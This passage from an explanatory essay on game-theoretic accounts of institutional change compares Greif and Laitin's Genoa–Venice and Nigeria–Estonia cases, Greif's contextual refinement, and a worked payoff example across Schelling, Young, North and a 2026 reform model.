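The Venetians also made elections very hard for a clan to control. To choose a Doge, the Great Council drew a committee of thirty by lot, and nine more rounds of lots and delegation followed before a candidate went to the assembly for approval. No committee could include two members of the same family, and nobody could vote on a relative. There were many other offices, with short terms, so every important clan could expect to hold some of them.

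A clan that tried to seize Venice could expect all the others to unite against it, because each of them would lose its share if the attempt succeeded. The shares grew as trade grew. The clans had little reason to fortify their houses or gather armed followers, and Greif and Laitin believe that people came to think of themselves more as Venetians and less as members of a clan. Growing wealth therefore reinforced the Venetian government, although it had undermined the one in Genoa.

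Here the evidence for the quasi-parameters comes mostly from the rules, which show what clans stood to gain by arming, and from the long peace that followed. But the peace could have another explanation. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice acquired better rules partly because its clans were already more equal in wealth and military strength. That equality might have kept the peace under other rules too.

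Venetian institutions also changed more than the word "self-reinforcing" implies. Trade made some families much richer than others, and after 1300 the wealthiest merchants closed politics to newcomers and kept much of the profit from trade for themselves. Political order survived, but its benefits were no longer widely shared.

### Nigeria and Estonia

The second comparison is forward-looking and concerns the divisions along which people vote. Greif and Laitin count these divisions as an institution because people make them and no individual can change them alone. In Nigeria after independence in 1960, parties represented the largest tribe in each region. In Estonia after 1991, the main division was between Estonians and Russian-speakers.

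The quasi-parameter is the country's ethnic make-up, which economists often measure by the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups. This probability changes if people assimilate or leave, though most economists treat it as fixed. About 30% of Estonia's population were Russian-speakers with roots elsewhere. If everyone else counts as Estonian, the probability is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3², or 42%. If half of the Russian-speakers came to count as Estonian, it would fall to about 26%.

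Greif and Laitin expected something like this. Russian-speakers saw Estonian culture as high-status, and young people who learned the language could take part in national and European institutions. The ethnic division would then matter less, and perhaps class would replace it. Greif and Laitin saw no such incentive in Nigeria, because the other groups did not see the largest group as high-status. A tribe with its own state also received a share of federal oil revenue, so smaller and smaller groups had a reason to insist that they were different. The original three regions had become 36 states by 1996.

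This comparison has one advantage over the medieval one, because Greif and Laitin published their forecasts before they knew the outcome. But their choice of quasi-parameter for Nigeria is odd. They classify federalism as a parameter, although tribal politics kept producing new states and each new state gave other tribes a reason to demand their own. The number of states fits the definition of a quasi-parameter better than the ethnic make-up, which Greif and Laitin expect to stay the same.

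### Choosing quasi-parameters after the fact

The difficulty in the Nigerian example is general, because almost any institution affects wealth, loyalties, knowledge and the size of groups. A historian who already knows whether an institution collapsed or survived can look through these effects for one that fits the outcome. Nobody has measured δ or the payoffs in medieval Genoa, so historians must also use the outcome to infer the margin by which peace held.

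Greif and Laitin accept much of this. They write that the line between parameters and quasi-parameters is not rigid and depends on observation, and that a "tautological residue" will remain until researchers test such models on new cases. They propose checking whether marriages between members of different clans became more common in Venice, as they should have if clans became less important there than in Genoa. This is a good test because they did not use marriage records to build their explanation, but they did not carry it out. They also say they have not worked out which features of an institution make it reinforce or undermine itself.

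Greif and Laitin's cases suggest that growing wealth strengthens a government that shares it among all the clans and weakens one under which a single clan could hope to take it. One could apply this to other cities by first examining how they divided the gains from trade and then checking whether they stayed peaceful.

Greif and Laitin also apply the idea to research on dictatorship by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where it gives a definite prediction. In that work, a leader's supporters are more loyal when they make up a small share of the people who could fill their positions, because each is easier to replace. But the people the leader excludes have a reason to emigrate. If 1,000 supporters come from a pool of 100,000, their share rises from 1% to about 2% once half of the others have left, and they have less to fear from changing sides. Researchers can count emigrants while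 the dictator is still in power.

### What replaces a failed institution

In the repeated game, it is obvious that both players will cheat once cooperation ends. Actual societies usually have many possible equilibria, so it is harder to predict which will come next. Greif and Kingston say that the approach yields refutable predictions about which institutions can prevail in a given situation, but when many can, those predictions don't identify which one will.

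In *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006), Greif argues that people build new institutions largely out of old ones. When an institution fails, its rules, beliefs, norms and organisations outlast it. People remember them and know that others do too, whereas somebody has to invent an alternative, explain it and persuade everyone that others will follow it. Greif calls this a "fundamental asymmetry".

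Beliefs can survive a disaster that seems to refute them. After the destruction of the First Temple in the sixth century BC, the Jews had to reconcile their defeat and exile with God's promise to protect them. The prophets explained the defeat as a punishment for disobedience, which preserved belief in the promise. Organisations last for more practical reasons. They already have staff, information and routines, and unlike organisations that do not exist yet, they can lobby for a place in the new order.

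Greif therefore expects people to repair a failing institution before they replace it. At first, German merchants abroad protected themselves against abusive rulers through local associations of whoever was trading in that town. As trade grew, these associations were no longer strong enough, and the merchants shifted coordination to the Hanseatic League, an organisation of many cities. Wholesale change is more likely after a severe crisis, especially if people can copy a model that has worked elsewhere, as Ottoman reformers copied Western institutions after military defeat.

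In a method he calls contextual refinement, Greif uses game theory to rule out institutions that would not enforce themselves, and history to rule out those that do not fit what people already believe and know how to do. The method works fairly well for Genoa in 1194. The Genoese kept their clans and still expected any clan to attack if it could, but added an outsider to restore the balance. The Venetian system would have required each clan to trust that all the others would unite against an attacker, and little in Genoa's recent history supported that belief.

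The method narrows the possible outcomes but cannot determine which one will occur. Clans that expected to fight could also have come under the winner's rule or kept fighting, and they hired a podestà only under pressure from the emperor. Greif also concedes that he cannot say which inherited beliefs and norms people will apply to a new situation. If a village has a strong norm against stealing from neighbours, for instance, a travelling merchant still cannot know from that norm whether his goods are safe there.

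## One change in payoffs followed through each account

Young's buyers and sellers, North's serfs and the clans of Genoa faced such different situations that it is hard to tell where the theories disagree. Applying them all to one event makes them easier to compare. Suppose the people on Myerson's poor island have been aggressive for generations. Then mutual friendliness becomes worth 70 to each of them instead of 50, perhaps because of a new crop that takes two people to harvest, and nothing else changes.

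| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 70, 70 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Mutual aggression is still a strict equilibrium, because a player who meets an aggressor gets 20 by fighting back and nothing by being friendly. If *p* is the probability that his partner is friendly, a player is indifferent when 70*p* = 20 + 20*p*, so he should now be friendly if *p* is above 2/5, instead of two-thirds. A player who alone abandons mutual friendliness loses 30, and one who alone abandons mutual aggression loses 20. The products of the two players' losses are 900 and 400, so friendliness is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

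If people sample twelve past plays, it takes five errors to overturn aggression, down from eight, and eight to overturn friendliness, up from four.

Nobody on the island earns the 70, since nobody is friendly. Young assumes that players know their own payoffs, so his islanders would still take account of the new crop. People who only repeat what has worked for them would not find out about it until two of them happened to be friendly at the same meeting.

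### Waiting for a signal or a run of errors

In Schelling's account, the higher payoff doesn't change behaviour by itself, because each islander still expects aggression. But it lowers the confidence a signal has to create. A cue that made people 60% sure of a friendly partner was too weak when friendliness had a payoff of 50, and it is strong enough now. News of the crop could be that cue if somebody announced it to the whole island at once. An islander who heard it privately would know that friendliness had become more valuable, but not whether anyone else knew. A leader would also have to inspire less confidence than before.

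After the change, team reasoning and level-*k* reasoning both predict that strangers with no history will be friendly. Team reasoners were already friendly in this game. A level-1 player who thinks an unreflective partner is equally likely to be friendly or aggressive used to be aggressive, but now expects 35 from friendliness and 30 from aggression. But the islanders have a history, and a level-1 player who had learned from it what to expect would still be aggressive.

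In Young's model, the favoured convention switches from aggression to friendliness as soon as the payoff passes 60, but behaviour need not visibly change at that point. With an error rate of 5% and one meeting a day, the same rough formula as before gives an expected wait for five errors of about 3.2 million days, or nearly 9,000 years. This is down from 70 million years, but still far longer than an islander's lifetime. Once the errors coincide, the rest of the change could take less than two months. Friendliness would then last about 70 million years, instead of 440 years.

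These waits depend heavily on who learns about whom. If people sampled six plays instead of twelve, three errors would overturn aggression, and the wait would be about 22 years. If 400 islanders lived in a ring and dealt only with their two neighbours, the wait would be weeks. A person with one friendly and one aggressive neighbour now does better by being friendly, so two neighbours who are friendly by mistake can convert the people on either side. If such pairs are the only source of change, and friendliness spreads from each pair by one person a day in both directions, about two-thirds of the ring will be friendly after three weeks and nearly everyone after six.

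A determined minority would also have a better chance of winning converts. If a quarter of the islanders were always friendly, about 16% of people would remember enough friendly partners to prefer friendliness, compared with 0.04% when its payoff was 50. Young allows for preachers and "assorted 'radicals'" who win converts in this way, though he thinks ordinary variation in behaviour is probably a more important source of change.

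The colour experiment suggests that a 40% threshold is still hard to reach, since societies with thresholds around that level seldom switched without a poll or some other help.

### Paying for new rules

North treats the new crop as a change in relative prices and asks whether anyone now gains by spending resources on a new arrangement. When friendliness paid 50, the chief of an island of 100 people preferred the 600 a day he made by selling weapons to the 500 he could make from a court. With friendliness worth 70, he can tax everyone 45, leaving them the same 25 as before, spend 2,000 on the court and keep 2,500. He would set up the court once the payoff passed 51, well before the favoured convention changes in Young's model.

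But if he earned 3,000 from weapons, he would block the court even at 70. North's prediction depends on who controls the rules and what they stand to lose, neither of which appears in the payoff table.

The islanders might also act without the chief. Two neighbours who agreed to be friendly to each other would gain 100 a day between them, up from 60. If negotiating and policing the pact used up 80 a day, it would be worth making now but would not have been before. Players in Young's model cannot make such a pact because each chooses separately, and the first person to be friendly usually gets nothing. Two people with a pact change together, so neither loses by going first.

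North's islanders still have to realise that a better arrangement exists. Hudik (2021), in *Push factors of endogenous institutional change*, proposes that dissatisfaction can start the search. Even in a Nash equilibrium, people can know that something must be done but still have to work out what. That would help to explain why somebody on an aggressive island looks for an alternative that nobody there has tried.

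### Whether aggression raised the payoff itself

Greif and Laitin would ask why the payoff rose. If a ship brought the new crop, the change came from outside, and their theory adds little to North's. But suppose the islanders had hoarded goods for years because they had nobody to trade with, so a friendly exchange gradually became worth more. The payoff would then be a quasi-parameter, and aggression would be self-undermining, because people would need less and less confidence to give it up.

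Friendliness could then undermine itself too. Once people had traded away their hoards, the payoff might fall back to 50, and four errors instead of eight would be enough to overturn friendliness. An outside observer could tell whether a new crop or hoarding had raised the payoff by looking at Myerson's other island, where people have always been friendly. A new crop would raise the payoff on both islands, but hoarding only on the aggressive one.

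Even this kind of erosion would never end aggression by itself. In the Genoese case, and in the repeated game where cooperation wears out, the old behaviour eventually stopped being an equilibrium. Here, aggression remains an equilibrium however valuable friendliness becomes, because a person facing an aggressor gets 20 from aggression and 0 from friendliness, and the 70 does not affect that choice. Play would have to change one of those two payoffs enough to make friendliness the better reply. For example, if the islanders gradually destroyed each other's property until mutual aggression was worth less than 0, they would give it up without any signal, error or court.

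### Reforms that leave the old equilibrium in place

The same distinction is central to a recent model of reform. In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) assume what they call status-quo inertia. If *q*, the equilibrium that people play before a reform, is still a Nash equilibrium of *H*, the game they face afterwards, they go on playing it. The assumption represents habit, sunk investments, shared expectations and everything else that keeps people acting as they did before.

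They distinguish four kinds of intervention:

- A price-only intervention adds taxes or subsidies to the payoffs and leaves everyone with the same actions. Subsidising mutual friendliness from 50 to 70 would be one.
- An addition gives somebody a new action, such as trading in a guarded market, and leaves the old ones available.
- A deletion removes an action, as confiscating the islanders' weapons might.
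- A replacement removes an action and supplies another, such as taking a quarrel to a judge instead of fighting.

A price change or an addition fails if the old equilibrium survives it, while a deletion or a replacement succeeds if it eliminates the old equilibrium and leaves exactly one other equilibrium.

These results need little proof because they follow from two of the model's assumptions. The first is that people keep to an equilibrium that survives. The second is that they always play some equilibrium, so if the old one is gone and only one remains, they must play that one. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues say themselves that the persistence result "follows immediately from the definition". The model is more useful as a checklist than as a theory of why people stay put.

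According to the checklist, no subsidy to mutual friendliness will change the islanders' behavior, whether it raises the payoff to 70 or to 7,000. A fine of 21 for aggression would change it, because an aggressor who met another aggressor would then lose 1 and could get 0 by being friendly. Paying 21 to anyone who is friendly, regardless of what his partner does, would also work.

Both of those interventions change only prices, so the model gives no general reason to prefer removing actions to pricing them. In the paper's numerical example, two people who use an old technology get 3 each, and someone who switches to the new one alone gets 1. A small subsidy for adopters fails, but any subsidy above 2 ends the old equilibrium. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues accept that large enough price changes work, though they emphasise deletion and replacement.

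It is also hard to delete an action by law. Under a ban on aggression, people can still fight but face a penalty, so the ban only changes the payoffs in what Hurwicz called the true game, and it works only if somebody has a reason to enforce it. Physical destruction can remove an option, as in one of the paper's examples, the 1967 Israeli attack that destroyed Egyptian aircraft on the ground. On the island, disarming one side would be enough. If sellers could not be aggressive, buyers would get 70 from friendliness and 40 from aggression, so mutual friendliness would be the only equilibrium.

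Replacement has a further difficulty in coordination games. Suppose a reformer abolishes the old technology and introduces a third one. The second is still available, and each works well if everybody adopts it, so there will usually be two equilibria again. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues acknowledge that some other principle must then decide between them, and suggest that a replacement can itself be a focal point. If so, Schelling's account explains how people choose between the two equilibria.

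The paper also illustrates the four categories with wars and business rivalries, but it doesn't use these cases to test them. The categories are loose enough to fit almost any outcome. Netflix's streaming service counts as a replacement because it displaced video shops, although the shops still existed when people began to stream films. Blockbuster's postal rentals, which failed, count as an addition. These labels describe which service succeeded without explaining why. The most useful case shows that removing an option can make things worse. Intel required the computer maker HP to buy at least 95% of its business desktop processors from Intel, which largely removed HP's option of buying from Intel's rival AMD.

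If nobody ever errs, adaptive play in Young's model never leaves a strict equilibrium, so it satisfies the status-quo inertia assumption. When people sometimes err, the two models' predictions diverge as the reward grows. If the payoff from mutual friendliness exceeded 260, one friendly partner in a sample of twelve would be enough to make a person friendly. Young's model would then predict a rapid change, while the inertia model would still predict none.

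The colour experiment supports Young's account here. In the societies with low thresholds, blue was still an equilibrium of each round because anyone who switched alone lost out, yet nearly all of these societies abandoned it. Inertia is therefore a reasonable approximation when change requires many people to switch, but a poor one when it requires few.

### The accounts side by side

The table compares the accounts in general, with the islanders in the last row.

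| | Schelling | Young | North | Greif and Laitin | Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of change | A signal that shifts expectations | Errors or experiments that happen to coincide | New relative prices, tastes or beliefs | Side effects of the institution, often with an outside shock | A reform that ends the old equilibrium |
| Agent | Anyone whom everybody notices | Nobody in particular | Entrepreneurs and their organisations | The players, once the old behaviour stops paying | A reformer |
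| Speed | Immediate once expectations shift | Long calm, then a quick change | Mostly gradual | Slow erosion, then a quick change | Immediate or never |
| Direction | Wherever the signal points | Towards the convention that is hardest to overturn | Whatever benefits those able to change the rules | Open, though people build on what they inherited | To the remaining equilibrium, if there is only one |
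| Role of design | Large, if the design is public | Small | Large, but customs limit its effects | Moderate, mainly in repairing or replacing a failing institution | Decisive |
| Efficiency | No general tendency | Likely in pure coordination games, otherwise uncertain | No general tendency | No general tendency | Depends on what the reformer removes |
| When friendliness rises to 70 | Aggression continues until a signal arrives | Friendliness becomes the long-run convention, perhaps after a very long wait | People make pacts or set up a court if it pays them to | Depends on whether aggression caused the rise | Aggression continues |

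The accounts differ most on the speed of change. Kingston and Caballero (2008), in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*, describe change as an accumulation of many small changes in North's account and as rapid switches between long periods of stability in Young's.

### Gradual change and sudden change

North and Young reach these opposite conclusions from apparently the same premise. In his five propositions about institutional change, North says that complementarities and network externalities make change "overwhelmingly incremental". Both terms mean that one arrangement becomes more valuable as people adopt others that go with it. In Young's model, people also gain by doing what others do, which is why change comes suddenly.

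North is thinking of connections between rules that fit together, such as property law, mortgages and title insurance. Someone who wants to change one rule has to leave the others alone, so he makes a small change that fits with them. Young is thinking of connections between many people who follow the same rule. Each person waits for the others to switch, so hardly anyone switches until nearly everyone does.

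A slower version of the crop example shows how both patterns could arise on the same island. Suppose the payoff to mutual friendliness rises by 1 a year for twenty years, from 50 to 70. Twenty pairs of neighbours could make pacts, at a daily cost of 61 for the first pair, 63 for the second, and so on up to 99 for the twentieth. Each year the gain from a pact rises by 2, so one more pair makes a pact. Everybody else meets strangers and follows the island's convention. The number of errors needed to overturn aggression among strangers falls from eight to seven in the fifth year, to six in the tenth and to five in the eighteenth. People who meet strangers may all remain aggressive throughout this time, and then switch to friendliness within a few weeks.

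A historian who counted pacts would report gradual change, while one who watched strangers in the market would report no change for twenty years and then perhaps a sudden break.

The same change can also look gradual or sudden depending on how closely one looks. Suppose each of 1,000 manors has a 2% chance of giving up serfdom in any year, and those that do so complete the change within that year. Half of them would change in about 35 years, and the national total of manors without serfdom would rise smoothly even though each manor changed abruptly. North describes serfdom's decline as thousands of small alterations, which fits both this case and one in which each manor relaxed its terms a little every decade.

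#### Where the two accounts still conflict

Differences of scale explain only part of the disagreement between North and Young. In his 1990 book, North compares revolutions to punctuated equilibrium, the pattern Young expects, but adds that change is "seldom as discontinuous as it appears on the surface" because informal constraints survive when formal rules change. In Young's model, however, conventions are informal constraints, and they change suddenly.

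North also has an explanation of gradual change that Young's model leaves out, which is that people who can picture only small improvements will make only small ones. He argues that medieval lords and serfs both took their positions as master and servant for granted, so neither imagined an agreement between equals. With perfect understanding of their situation and no increasing returns, they would have agreed at once on something far more efficient. Young's players choose from a fixed list of actions that they know from the start, so this limit cannot arise in his model.

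Other theorists disagree about whether formal or informal rules change faster. Kingston and Caballero describe Oliver Williamson's scheme, in which customs change over centuries or millennia, constitutions and property laws over decades or centuries, and the arrangements that govern particular dealings over years. Gérard Roland agrees that culture changes slowly, but thinks it forces sudden changes in politics and law, much as pressure builds up along a fault line until there is an earthquake. North instead expects the law to change first and customs to adjust afterwards.

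But some informal rules change quickly. In a Philippine village that Vernon Ruttan studied, farmers changed their land tenancies through private agreements much faster than he thinks legislation could have. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began in a coffee house in the early 1700s and had almost no formal structure for at least fifty years. When its members adopted formal rules, they mainly wrote down what they already did.

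The word "informal" causes part of the confusion. Kingston and Caballero point out that it covers unwritten agreements that people can change by agreeing to, moral convictions that people hold for their own sake, and conventions that each person follows because others do. The pacts on the island are unwritten agreements and can change one at a time. Aggression among strangers is a convention, the only one of the three kinds that Young's model describes. Moral convictions might change slowly in each person whatever happens to the other two kinds. The claim that customs change slowly is therefore too broad to test.

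#### What evidence could decide between them

To test Young's account against North's, historians would need dated records of individual villages, manors or contracts, because national totals look much the same whether each village changes gradually or all at once. If Young is right about a particular rule, most villages at any moment should follow either the old practice or the new one almost uniformly. If people are making separate bargains, as North supposes, many villages should have a mix of both practices, and the mix should shift a little whenever prices do. Manor court records like those that Raven used in Essex could show which pattern labour services followed, if enough of them survive from neighbouring manors.

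A price that rises and then falls would be more informative. Suppose the payoff to mutual friendliness returns from 70 to 60. The gain from a pact falls from 100 to 80, so the ten pairs with the most expensive pacts give them up. Strangers who have adopted friendliness as a convention keep to it, since it is still an equilibrium and still takes six errors to overturn. The test is less clear if most of a pact's cost is in setting it up. People would then keep their pacts when the price fell, as North's argument about increasing returns implies, and both accounts would predict the same thing.

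Evidence that people influenced one another would also help, but it is easy to mistake a common cause for influence. The Black Death made labour scarce on thousands of English manors at once, so many lords might have offered better terms in the same year even if none of them cared what the others did. Researchers would need a shock that hit some manors but not their neighbours. If the unaffected manors also changed, and changed sooner where more of their neighbours had, that would point to tipping. Researchers would still have to rule out the kind of competition North describes, in which lords raise their offers to stop serfs from leaving for better terms next door.
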